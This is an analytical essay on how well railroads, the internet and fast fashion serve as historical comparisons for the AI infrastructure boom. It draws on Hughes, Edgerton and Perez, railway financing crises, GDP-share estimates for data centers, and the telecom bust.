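# Railroads, the internet and fast fashion as comparisons for the adoption of AI

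## How historians explain the spread of infrastructure

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. It runs in data centers, buildings full of specialized computers, and companies are spending very large sums to build more. People who want to know how far AI will spread, and whether the spending will pay off, usually compare it to an older technology. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) reports a widespread belief that AI will drive growth for many years, as the railroad, electric power, the car, the personal computer and the internet did. Railroads and the internet are popular comparisons. People who focus more on what AI produces than on the infrastructure behind it sometimes compare it to fast fashion instead.

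The railroad comparison is based on cost and permanence. Nineteenth-century investors financed track in a series of booms. Several ended in crashes, but the trains kept running after the investors had lost their money. Writers who compare AI with railroads expect that some of the people who pay for data centers will also lose money, and that everyone else will be able to build on the network that remains.

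Telecommunications companies spent heavily on laying optical cable for the internet in the late 1990s. Many of them went bankrupt soon after, but the number of people online kept growing. Writers who compare AI to the internet sometimes mean the building of the network and sometimes people's growing use of it.

Fast fashion is cheap clothing that companies design, make and sell within weeks, in small batches that follow current taste. A paragraph or picture from an AI model also costs little, and its owner may look at it once and forget it. The comparison is about what happens to a trade and its customers when output becomes cheap, plentiful and short-lived, and it explains very little about data centers.

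Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or places. A build-out is the construction of the physical capacity the technology needs, such as track, cable or data centers. The two can happen at very different speeds, and a company that adds capacity before it has enough paying users to cover the cost is building ahead of demand. People can use a new technology for substitution or for new capability. Substitution means using a cheaper or faster way to do something people already did, such as sending an email instead of a letter. New capability means doing something people did not do before because it was impossible or cost too much, such as holding a weekly video call between grandparents and grandchildren on different continents.

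Writers also call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. In *Engines of Power*, an article on electricity, AI and military power, Ding and Dafoe (2021) distinguish the range of a technology's uses from their variety. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only for fastening, so screws have range without much variety, while computers have both. Ding and Dafoe add that the gains from a general-purpose technology depend on changes in the things around it, as factory owners found when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and saved very little. They think AI plausibly belongs in this class. Cheap clothing plainly does not, which limits what we can learn from fast fashion about AI as a whole.

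Historians and economists have argued for decades about what makes a technology spread from a few places to most. Four of their explanations are relevant to AI.

### Idle capacity and the customers who fill it

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes traced the growth of whole systems of electric light and power in the United States, Britain and Germany. Memorials in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes* credit him with defining the field's vocabulary. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) includes in such a system not only turbines, dynamos and high-voltage lines but also utility management, engineering schools, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. In his view, a technology spreads when people he called system builders get all of these parts to work together.

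A growing system advances unevenly. Hughes called the part that lags and holds back the rest a reverse salient, after a bulge in the battle line at Verdun. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview in American Heritage, he said "bottleneck" was too rigid and too simple a word for a front that moves forward and back along its whole length. For Thomas Edison, the reverse salient in electric lighting was a filament that burned out too soon. Progress in one part of a system often causes another to lag. When ships gained iron hulls and electric motors, both disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns had meanwhile gained range, so a small compass error sent a shell further off target. Elmer Sperry and other inventors then developed the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation.

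In a costly network the part that lags is often the customers. Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago utility in 1892, and in *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of the book *American Genesis*, Hughes presents him as a master of system building. Nobody could store electricity economically. Insull's company therefore needed enough generators for the busiest moment of a December evening, and it paid interest on all of them through the night, when few people wanted power. Engineers measure the problem with the load factor:

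load factor = average load over a period ÷ highest load in that period

A power station whose load peaks at 100 kilowatts in the evening and averages 40 over the day has a load factor of 40 percent and sells 960 kilowatt-hours a day. If interest on the plant is $48 a day, each kilowatt-hour carries 5 cents of interest. Suppose the owner then finds a chemical works that will take 50 kilowatts from midnight until eight in the morning, when the other customers together need less than that. Daily sales rise by 400 kilowatt-hours and the average load rises to about 57 kilowatts, but the peak stays at 100, so the owner needs no new machines. The load factor rises to about 57 percent, and interest per kilowatt-hour falls to about 3.5 cents.

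Insull taught this arithmetic to engineering students in an 1898 lecture, published in Scientific American Supplement's *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*. A small fancy-goods shop had a load factor of about 7 percent, a large dry-goods store 25 percent and an all-night restaurant 48 percent. He estimated that a utility selling at cost would have to charge the customer with the lowest load factor over four times as much per unit as the customer with the highest. Interest was the largest cost, and he advised the students to learn the cost of money before anything else.

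So he looked for customers who would use electricity at slack hours. A larger territory contains more kinds of customer, and over three decades he absorbed about twenty other Chicago utilities. He used his political influence to enlarge his company's franchise and called for state regulation, so that his lines could cross city and county limits. He also varied his charges, and in 1909 he opened an "Electric Shop" with domestic appliances on the ground floor and motor-driven machines below. Utilities elsewhere did much the same, but after the Second World War the air conditioners their salesmen had promoted created a new peak in demand on hot summer days. Hughes remarks that airlines, telephone companies and computer networks also have to fill slack hours as capital takes up more of their costs. So does a data center that answers questions as they arrive, although some computing jobs can wait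 until night.

The load factor leaves out machines that aren't needed even at the peak. If the station in the example owned 200 kilowatts of generators, its load factor would still be 57 percent, but its utilization, the share of installed capacity in use, would be 28 percent. Some engineers also called this ratio the "load factor." In a lecture on Steinmetz Decoded, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz called that usage undesirable because it took no account of surplus capacity. The distinction matters for any claim that a company has overbuilt, because a network may have a high load factor while half its capacity is unused.

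Insull also described how far ahead of demand a sensible utility builds. It bought enough land and buildings for many times its first year's output, and laid mains along every block with feeders far larger than it needed at the time, because adding more later would be expensive. It bought boilers and generators with room for only a year or so of growth, because it could simply order another machine. The answer to whether a company built too early may therefore differ between its wires and its generators, or between a data center's computers and its walls and power lines.

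Chicago ran a single electrical system from a few large stations, while Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. London's load factor was low, its power expensive and its consumption small, even though British engineers designed their small stations well and could buy American and German machines. Hughes attributed the difference to a series of laws that Parliament passed from 1882 onward. They kept electrical systems within parish and county boundaries, because local governments wanted to be able to regulate or acquire them. As a result, the London companies did not get a territory large enough for turbines like the ones Insull used in Chicago.

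Once a system is large, it has what Hughes called momentum. The firms that run it have capital, staff and habits that suit the existing design, so they favor small corrections and tend to turn away inventors who propose something different. This momentum need not last. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's phases of growth to the later life of large systems, when people rework them, fight over them or let them shrink.

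### Counting technologies by use

Hughes wrote mostly about people who build things. The British historian David Edgerton thinks his colleagues have given builders and inventors far too much attention. In *From innovation to use* (1999), he argues that most English-language history of technology deals with innovation and confuses innovation with technology. In an essay in Spanish, he quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's complaint that scholars had asked who did a thing first but had barely looked at how fast others adopted it.

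Edgerton judges technologies by how much people use them and by what they could have used instead. His most striking examples come from the Second World War. The historian of science Shapin retells them from Edgerton's book *The Shock of the Old* in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*. Germany spent about $500 million on the V-2 rocket. By Edgerton's estimate, all the V-2s together had less destructive power than one British air raid on a city. In Italy, one American mountain division relied on over 10,000 mules and horses, and General Patton, a tank commander, wished he had had many more. The rocket was newer, but the animals rank higher when technologies are judged by their usefulness.

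"Alternatives exist for nearly all technologies," Edgerton writes in a line quoted by American Scientist's reviewer, and old technologies persist for decades beside new ones. By this method, the worth of a new technology is the difference between it and the next best alternative. That difference may be small even when millions of people have switched, and it may be large in some places and zero in others. *Technology and Its Discontents*, a strategy+business piece introducing an interview with Edgerton, makes the related point that the world still relies mainly on older technologies such as aspirin and the internal combustion engine.

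For AI, this means measuring how often people use it, what they use it for, and what they would have done without it. The release date of the latest model hardly matters. The method is less useful for forecasting, because a technology that will succeed and one that will fail may both have few users in their first years. A count of electric lamps in 1885 would have given little hint of how widely Chicago would use electricity in 1925.

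### Speculation first, wide use later

The economist Carlota Perez gives a timetable for technological revolutions, which Hughes and Edgerton both decline to do. She follows Joseph Schumpeter, who defined capitalism by innovations carried out with borrowed money. In *Finance and technical change*, Perez (2004) lists five revolutions, beginning in 1771 (mechanized cotton and canals), 1829 (steam and railways), 1875 (steel, electricity and heavy engineering), 1908 (oil, cars and mass production) and 1971 (information and telecommunications). Each lasts about half a century and brings its own infrastructure.

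Each revolution also has two periods, with a crash between them. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2024) summary of the scheme, each period lasts 20 to 30 years. In the first, called installation, entrepreneurs start companies around a new technology, investors fund all sorts of experiments, and speculation grows into a bubble. When the bubble bursts, stagnation follows. In the second period, called deployment, the technology becomes normal, and its industries and infrastructure become more clearly defined. Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026) adds that the crash forces governments to regulate and to steer capital back toward practical uses.

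Perez explains the sequence by distinguishing production capital from financial capital. Production capital is tied up in equipment, staff, suppliers and know-how, so its owners cannot easily move it elsewhere. Owners of financial capital seek short-term returns and can move their money quickly. When an established set of technologies runs out of profitable improvements, manufacturers remain tied to it, while financiers put their idle money into newcomers that a prudent banker used to the old industries would have refused. In Perez's account, the resulting bubble creates credit on a huge scale for a technology that is not yet profitable. Once the technology has been funded this way, production capital takes over the lead.

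The mechanism is plausible, and it accounts for the reckless banking that accompanies great inventions, which Schumpeter had dismissed as an accident. The main objection concerns Perez's evidence, which consists of five cases that she selected and dated herself and fits to a fixed sequence. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, an otherwise warm review of her 2002 book, Roehner (2003) argues that no firm conclusion follows when a theory has more adjustable parts than there are observations, just as a straight line will always pass through any two points. He also notes that the book's six tables are mostly qualitative, and suggests looking at smaller revolutions, such as nylon, plastics and jet airliners, to get more cases.

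By her own dates, the revolutions are only loosely regular, starting 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. The average is 50, but anyone predicting a revolution every 50 years would have missed the third interval by 17 years and the fourth by 13.

Perez claims less for the scheme than many who cite it, calling it a tool for exploring history, "not a straitjacket to be forced upon history". Nearly two decades later, Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, report that they had hoped to pool the historical data behind the rival theories but found the data too scant and too disputed. Scholars do not even agree on the number of revolutions. Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum popularized a "fourth" one built on digital technology, when Perez had already counted a fifth. Perez and Murray Leach conclude that nobody can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, because each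 addresses a different question. That is a fair defense of the scheme as a way of interpreting the past, but it leaves little basis for using the scheme to predict the future.

Perez's scheme supports opposite forecasts for AI and gives no basis for choosing between them. One of the scenarios in Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* treats AI as the start of a sixth revolution, now in its speculative installation period, in which case a crash lies ahead. But AI runs on microelectronics, software and digital networks, all of which Perez lists under the revolution of 1971. A reader could as easily place AI late in the deployment period of that revolution, in which case the crash already came with the dot-com bust. Roehner, writing in January 2003, already put the economy past the frenzy and into the third of Perez's four phases.

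### What a build-out closes off

Historians of path dependence ask more narrowly how the things people have already built limit what they can easily do next. The keyboard layout on Shapin's laptop dates from an 1878 patent. Typists learn the layout that keyboards have, so manufacturers keep using it. Hughes similarly described the "burden" of technological history, saying that Americans were still driving large cars in the 1960s because an earlier generation had designed them for cheap fuel.

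Kayser-Bril (2026) asked several historians about precedents for AI in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, an essay for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Frank Uekötter of the Ruhr University Bochum answered that surface similarities between industrial developments are not enough, and that it is essential to analyze path dependence, the way past decisions limit or influence later ones. Applying this to AI, Kayser-Bril writes that the thousands of data centers that now exist might become the base of a new kind of infrastructure or end up like abandoned Olympic stadiums.

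His own precedent is the car in central Europe. Until the 1930s, he writes, many people there thought cars were dangerous and saw them as a sign of rich city dwellers' contempt for everyone else. Political and industrial leaders built highways, gave tax incentives and dismantled the alternatives, until living without a car was almost impossible. He expects the same for AI once phone makers build it into operating systems and governments promote it in schools and offices. He also thinks states might rescue the data centers to use them for surveillance, even if consumers never pay for them. The car is a real case in which construction and policy came first and use followed. The surveillance forecast is speculation, since the essay gives a motive for a rescue but no evidence of one. The essay does raise the possibility that people may come to use a technology because the alternatives are gone,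 which a count of willing customers would miss.

Path dependence resembles Hughes's momentum, the tendency of a system to keep growing in its old direction, and the two often occur together. But under path dependence, a past choice can rule out others even after growth has stopped. For example, a disused railway cutting can still limit where a town puts its streets.

### Whether supply or use leads

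Suppose a company has built a network and a quarter of it is in use. A manager who followed Insull would treat this as a sales problem and respond by lowering prices, expanding the territory and seeking new kinds of customer. Perez would call the low use normal for an installation period and expect other owners to profit from the network after a crash. Edgerton would suspect that people already have something that works well enough. A historian of path dependence would examine the commitments made by the company, its lenders and the government, which may keep the network running even if customers don't like it.

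These historians disagree about whether supply or demand comes first. For Perez, supply leads demand, and finance leads supply. Edgerton starts from use and treats the enthusiasm of builders and funders as poor evidence of anything, citing the V-2 as a warning. Hughes falls between them. Insull's turbines were too big for his existing market, so he had to enlarge it, which suggests that supply led. Yet he could do so because ordinary Chicagoans would buy power if it was cheap. London utilities sold electricity at a high profit to hotels and wealthy households, while the Berlin utility focused mainly on factories and transport. Hughes counts the American mass market as a component of the system, as he does the wires.

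One way to tell the views apart is to look at how customers respond to price cuts. If supply leads use, idle capacity should fill as its owners cut prices, and much of the new traffic should come from things nobody did at the old price. If use leads supply, capacity should fill only where it beats what people already have, and price cuts elsewhere should bring in few customers. Both patterns can appear in one network, so the answer may differ by type of customer.

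Perez's account also leaves out how long infrastructure lasts, which is a serious gap when applying it to AI. A twenty-year wait between construction and wide use does little harm to an embankment or a tunnel, but it ruins an asset with a short useful life (the years it earns money before it wears out or something better outclasses it). This matters because whoever buys a bankrupt owner's equipment after the crash needs it to still be useful.

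### When a comparison supports a prediction

Since none of the four accounts provides a general law, each comparison between AI and an older technology has to be judged separately. A workable rule is that a comparison supports a prediction only if the cause of the past outcome is also present now. Similarities in size, speed or excitement matter only if they helped cause that outcome.

After Robert Fulton's steamboats succeeded on the Hudson, he obtained a monopoly for the Mississippi, and his associates set up a factory in Pittsburgh to build similar boats, with long, narrow, deep hulls and efficient low-pressure engines. Both rivers were long and navigable, but the Hudson design needed water deep enough for the hull and clean enough for the engine's condenser, and the Mississippi was shallow, muddy and full of sandbars and snags. Hughes, drawing on the economic historian Louis Hunter, writes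 that by 1818 Fulton's type of boat had lost out to broad, shallow vessels with cruder high-pressure engines. These were lighter, had power in reserve for strong currents, and burned wood, which was cheap there. Fulton's comparison supported the prediction that steamboats would do well on the Mississippi, since people there also needed to move goods upstream, but not the prediction that his own design would.

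Predicting how the AI boom will end from the amount invested would be the same mistake. Martin Schmitt, a researcher at Paderborn University, told Kayser-Bril that the dot-com boom was comparable to the present one: investors put $100 billion into the American "new economy" in 2000 alone, and AI companies in the United States received a similar sum in 2025, though Kayser-Bril notes that other measures give other results. He adds that one might infer that the AI boom will end in massive losses too. It may, but investors lost money in 2000 because revenue came too late for many companies, or never came, not because of how much they had invested. Whether that will happen again depends on customers, prices and debts, which the investment totals don't measure.

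Writing for the American Historical Association (2026), the historian Douglas Sackman worries that the rush to put AI into education will one day look like the decision in the 1920s to put lead into gasoline. He attributes that decision to patents. Ethanol and tetraethyl lead both stopped engines from knocking, but only tetraethyl lead could be patented, so its makers kept the profit while the exhaust harmed other people. Because Sackman names a cause, his comparison is easier to check. For the same explanation to apply to AI, there would have to be a safer alternative that sellers neglect because they cannot own it, and a harm that falls on people outside the sale. Sackman fears for students who let the software do their thinking. Those students are its users, whereas lead also poisoned children whose families had never owned a car.

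## The case for the railroad comparison

People who compare AI with railroads expect many investors to lose money on a network that everyone else goes on using. They also argue that because investors put in far more than early customers can repay, the public gets the network sooner than cautious investors would have built it, and new owners can buy it cheaply after the crash. On this view, the prospect of a crash in AI is not evidence that the technology is a fad.

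Thompson (2025) calls the parallels uncanny when introducing an interview with the historian Richard White in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*. Ahamed (2026), a former investment manager who has written a book about the crash of 1873, is more alarmed in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, but still expects AI to be with us for decades, even if the boom suffers a setback. The case for the comparison relies on two episodes, one in Britain in the 1840s and one in the United States a generation later.

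### Britain's Railway Mania

British investors had good reason to like railways. The Liverpool and Manchester, which opened in 1830, paid steady dividends, and a wave of speculation in the mid-1830s ended better than skeptics had predicted. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology manias, argues in *This Time Is Different* (2010) that the lines of the 1830s eventually rewarded their investors. So by the 1840s the public had already seen experts' warnings about railways turn out to be wrong.

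Each new line needed its own act of Parliament, mainly because the company needed the power to force landowners to sell. Promoters surveyed a route, collected deposits from investors and lodged their plans by the end of November, and a parliamentary committee heard the case for and against in the next session. In 1844 the government set up a board under Lord Dalhousie to compare rival schemes, but dropped it the following year. After that, nobody was responsible for judging whether the country could pay for all the lines together. Promoters lodged plans for about 800 schemes by the 1845 deadline, and Parliament passed more than 260 railway acts in 1846.

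Investors could sign up for so many schemes because they didn't pay for a share all at once. They put down a deposit, often a tenth of the price, and the company could call for the rest in installments as it built the line. An investor might put down £5 on a £50 share. If buyers come to think the finished line will be worth £55 a share, they will pay £10 for the part-paid share, since they will still owe the other £45. A rise of a tenth in the line's value therefore doubles the investor's money. If the value falls by a tenth instead, to £45, the part-paid share is worth nothing. Someone with £200 in savings could put down deposits on 40 shares and owe another £1,800.

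Gareth Campbell's *Deriving the Railway Mania* (2013) likens railway shares to derivatives, arguing that they magnified gains as prices rose and that calls for cash later pushed prices down. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between the start of 1843 and August 1845. They slipped that autumn, when the Bank of England raised its interest rate, but most of the fall came later, as the companies began to build and called for cash, and shareholders sold what they could to raise it. Spending on construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at about 7 percent of national income. By 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Anyone judging the boom by share prices alone would have thought construction was ending when most of it was just beginning.

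Companies built about two-thirds of the roughly 9,500 miles of line that Parliament authorized during the mania. That was more than 6,000 miles, some of it built after 1850, in a country that had only about 2,000 miles open in 1843. Odlyzko notes that railways kept growing after the collapse. Passengers made roughly 70 million journeys in 1850 and more than twice as many in 1860.

The network that survived was not especially well designed. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), the economist Mark Casson estimates that about 13,000 miles of carefully planned line could have provided the same service as the 20,000 miles Britain eventually had. Companies had built rival lines between the same towns, and the public inherited those too, along with the cost of maintaining them.

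### Land grants, bonds and the Panic of 1873

The American boom depended much more on government. White told Thompson that Washington first financed a transcontinental line to keep California in the Union during the Civil War. Under the Pacific Railway Acts of 1862 and 1864, the government gave the companies alternate square-mile blocks of land along the route, which they could sell to settlers, and lent them bonds for each stretch of track they finished. Eastern railroad managers calculated that the line would have too little traffic to pay for itself. Congress had to double the subsidies in 1864 to get the project going.

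Even so, the subsidies didn't cover the cost, and capital was scarce in the United States after the war. The companies sold bonds in Europe, backed by their equipment, track, land grants and eventually future profits. Wary buyers might pay only $75 or $80 for a $100 bond. A railroad that sold a bond for $75 and paid $6 a year in interest was borrowing at 8 percent, and it would have to repay a third more than it had received. According to White, the men in charge accepted these terms because they could still get rich by taking their profits early and leaving the debts to the company. At the Union Pacific, insiders owned the construction firm, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railroad overpay it.

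Railroads without federal loans borrowed heavily as well. Ahamed reports that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction boom, because stock markets were still small. This made the companies fragile, because a company can skip a dividend without defaulting but can't miss an interest payment on its bonds. The network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and much of the new track duplicated existing lines or crossed thinly populated states. In the fall of 1872, only about 100 of 350 companies paid a dividend.

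Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had sold $2 billion of government bonds to the public during the Civil War. He later promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. Congress had given the railroad a huge land grant but no government bonds, so it depended on his bond sales. France and Prussia went to war in 1870, and European capital markets were in turmoil for two years. The Rothschilds would underwrite American railroad bonds only with a federal guarantee, which Congress would never have approved. By the start of 1873, Cooke had raised $14 million, and the company had laid less than a third of its track. He started lending it money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their funds at any time.

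On September 18, 1873, the big New York banks announced that they would lend Cooke's bank no more money, and it closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years the country's railroads had stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds, and construction of new lines had almost ceased. The depression that followed lasted more than five years.

### Who paid for the network

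Bankrupt railroads usually kept running. A court would put a receiver in charge while the creditors argued, because the track was worth far more as a railroad than as scrap iron. Suppose a company borrows $10 million at 7 percent to build a line that earns $350,000 a year after operating costs. It owes $700,000 a year in interest, so it fails. If new owners buy the line for $5 million, borrowed at the same rate, they owe $350,000 a year and break even on the same traffic. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875. Its bondholders exchanged their bonds for shares, and the company finished the line in 1883, ten years after Cooke's failure. It went bankrupt again in 1893.

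The comforting version of the comparison treats a crash as a transfer from investors to the public, and Odlyzko's point about growth after the Railway Mania supports it. Ahamed also writes that the railroads survived and drove American growth for half a century. He draws a different lesson because he is concerned with the crash itself, which he estimates set the network back by half a decade. The comforting version also leaves out the losses of people who had never bought a railroad bond, such as workers who lost their jobs in the depression.

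In *Railroaded* (2011), White objects that companies built the transcontinentals too early, doing great social harm. In the passage that Thompson quotes, White lists "bankruptcies, two depressions, environmental harm, financial crises, and social upheaval" among what they left behind. The railroads also hastened the dispossession of Native Americans. White says settlers in places such as Utah and Nevada found little to produce, while new farms farther east glutted the market with crops. The transcontinentals were supposed to carry goods from coast to coast more cheaply than the steamship route through Panama. They could not compete, so the western railroads eventually bought the steamship company to raise its rates.

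The disagreement comes down to what the boom is compared with. White compares it with a West that got railroads later, once there were enough people and goods to fill the trains. Others could compare it with a West that never got them, which makes almost any line look valuable. On White's comparison, the boom's only benefit was to bring the network some years earlier, and that benefit has to outweigh all the damage. Economic historians have tested whether railroads were built ahead of settlement, and their answers vary by region. White's case is strongest for the lines across the Great Plains and the mountains, and much weaker for Britain in the 1840s, where the towns already existed.

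White's argument is also the harder one for AI enthusiasts to answer. They would have to show that the public gains enough from having the data centers in, say, 2028 rather than 2035, not just that people will still use AI after a crash. That gain shrinks if the equipment wears out in the meantime.

### Railroads and data centers as a share of GDP

Comparisons of size usually divide investment by GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, because a dollar was worth far more in 1872 than in 2026. The figures most often cited for AI come from Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School. His paper *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) compared AI with four earlier American build-outs in a draft dated March, and he revised it in September for a conference at Brookings, a research institute in Washington.

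| Build-out | March 2026 draft, yearly average | Later version, yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | – |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| AI (projected) | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.63% (2025–2032) |

The first four rows are estimates of actual spending, while the last is a projection. For the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh started with a campus that draws 200 megawatts and costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Announced and planned projects came to as much as 200 gigawatts, or a thousand such campuses, which would cost $8.2 trillion. He spread that over eight years, assumed that GDP would grow by 5 percent a year including inflation, and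 got 2.8 percent of GDP.

In September Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that developers would complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. He expects that they will never finish a further 227 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), which also reports the later railroad and telecom figures. His projection of total spending still rose, to $10.3 trillion. He kept his cost estimate at $41 billion per gigawatt, so the 183 gigawatts account for roughly $7.5 trillion. Most of the rest must be spending by 2032 on campuses that would open afterward.

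Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, an article on the financial site 24/7 Wall St., gives a lower figure for AI, 3.22 percent of GDP and $9 trillion, against 2.24 percent for railroads. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), a podcast page from October, gives 3.63 percent and $10.3 trillion, the same as the September draft. Both pairs of numbers imply nearly the same GDP, so the difference is in projected spending. The lower figure may come from another version of the paper, but 3.63 percent is the figure to use.

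The railroad figure is probably too low. In an October interview with Brookings, reported by EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh said that he had assembled the historical numbers on different bases and that the railroad estimate excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The AI estimate includes computers, which are about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Without them, projected spending on buildings and power is only about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure. Adding the trains to the railroad figure instead would narrow AI's lead by an unknown amount.

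Other writers give much higher numbers for railroads, mostly because they quote peaks. Ahamed puts the average for the 1870s and 1880s at about 2.5 percent, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's, but says spending reached $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5 percent of GDP. An article from Columbia Business School is therefore mistaken in describing AI's projected 2.8 percent as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", since it exceeds only the railroads' average.

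The venture capitalist Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts peak railroad spending at 6 percent of GDP and calculates that AI spending would have to reach $2.1 trillion a year by 2030 to match it. The 6 percent comes at second hand from a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer. A peak that high is quite possible. Nobody compiled official GDP figures in the 1870s, so the share depends on economists' later estimates. Ahamed's $400 million is 5 percent of an $8 billion economy but would be 5.7 percent of a $7 billion one. Adding rolling stock or the cost of replacing worn-out track would raise the share further.

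AI investment so far is well below all of these. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, put it at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022. Epoch AI adds up data center construction, networking equipment and spending on computers above its earlier trend, and counts only investment in the United States. Ahamed gets 2 to 3 percent by counting everything the big technology companies and AI startups expect to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide.

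The claim that AI is a bigger build-out than the railroads is still a forecast. Even if AI investment averaged 2 percent of GDP in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average more than 4 percent over the following six years for Van Nieuwerburgh's projection to come true. Railroad investment was near that level at the peak of its boom.

### Borrowing for data centers

The size of the spending matters to the comparison mainly because companies that spend more than they earn need outside money, and Cooke's bank failed when others stopped lending. In November 2025, Thompson listed financing as a difference between the two booms because the richest technology companies were still paying for most data centers out of their own cash flow. He added that this might be changing fast, because borrowing had surged that autumn.

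Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, five of the companies that run the largest data centers, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Ahamed thinks competition is driving the spending. Each company may know that together they are building too much, but the rewards for winning look so large that none wants to hold back. He also compares the recent war in the Middle East to the war of 1870. The recent war has raised long-term interest rates and may reduce the supply of capital from the Gulf.

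Meta's Hyperion data center is financed with roughly 90 percent debt, a higher share than most railroads had. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and in October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion toward a total cost of about $30 billion. But Hyperion's lenders are relying on Meta for repayment, while the Northern Pacific's relied on traffic and land sales that didn't yet exist. Meta has agreed to five successive four-year leases, starting in 2029. It can leave at the end of any of them, but if the buildings then sell for less than a guaranteed minimum, it must make up the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that this arrangement costs Meta at least one percentage point more in interest than borrowing directly, and keeps the debt off its balance sheet.

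In 1873, a local shortage of customers could bankrupt a railroad. A similar shortage would not make Hyperion default unless Meta were also in trouble. The risk is greater where the final customer is a young AI company with modest revenue and large commitments, and Ahamed thinks one of these companies could conceivably run out of money.

An AI crash might also damage the wider economy in a different way. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the build-out had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the effect to about 0.6 percent. The model is roughly symmetric, so an end to the boom would lower GDP by about as much, but faster. By this estimate, falling share prices are as large a danger as the end of construction.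 Furman, an economist, warns that this is one model and not definitive, and such models are better suited to estimating the effects of a fall in spending than those of a chain of lender failures like the one in 1873.

Government backing would make the two cases more alike. When Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal guarantee to help finance AI infrastructure, a Brookings commentary cited federal support for the transcontinental railroad as a precedent. Friar used vaguer wording after the idea drew an angry response online. A guarantee would make taxpayers liable for loans that private companies had chosen to take on, the arrangement White condemns in the Pacific Railway Acts.

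## The case for the internet comparison

The companies that laid fiber-optic cable across the United States in the late 1990s borrowed from private lenders and equipment manufacturers, without land grants or federal bonds. Many went bankrupt within six years of the law that opened their market. Some people who compare AI with the internet expect AI companies to repeat this boom and bust. Others base the comparison on how users get access. In the 1990s, millions of people reached the web through telephone lines and home computers they already had, much as people now reach AI through their phones and browsers.

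The telecom comparison predicts losses for lenders and shareholders, while the web comparison predicts growing use. Both can be true at once. Around 2001, telecom investors lost money while web use kept growing, so ChatGPT's rapid growth doesn't show that the people paying for data centers are safe from losses.

### Many cables on the same routes

AT&T ran American telephone service as a regulated monopoly until 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke it up. Long-distance calling became competitive, but regional companies kept their local monopolies. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local and long-distance companies into each other's markets. A newcomer to local service could build its own lines, lease parts of the incumbent's network, or resell the incumbent's service. In *The Great Telecom Implosion*, the sociologist Starr (2002) writes that the old rules had kept telecom companies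 from going broke, and that the industry celebrated their removal.

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the telecom boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They attribute both to simultaneous changes in technology and regulation, which made market forecasts very uncertain, and the forecasts turned out to be very wrong. The most famous one assumed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which the World Bank (2026) traces to the long-distance company WorldCom. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Yearly investment by listed telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000.

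Much of the money went into duplicate networks. Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described the result as "nearly identical networks" at a July 2002 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006). Global Crossing, one of the builders, started in 1997 and completed 101,000 miles of fiber routes reaching 27 countries. Its chief executive, John Legere, told the senators that it had to build ahead of demand because a cable takes so long to plan, finance and lay. Independent analysts had predicted that growing traffic would use up any surplus within a year or two. But a company can't work out from a forecast of total traffic how much of it rivals will carry.

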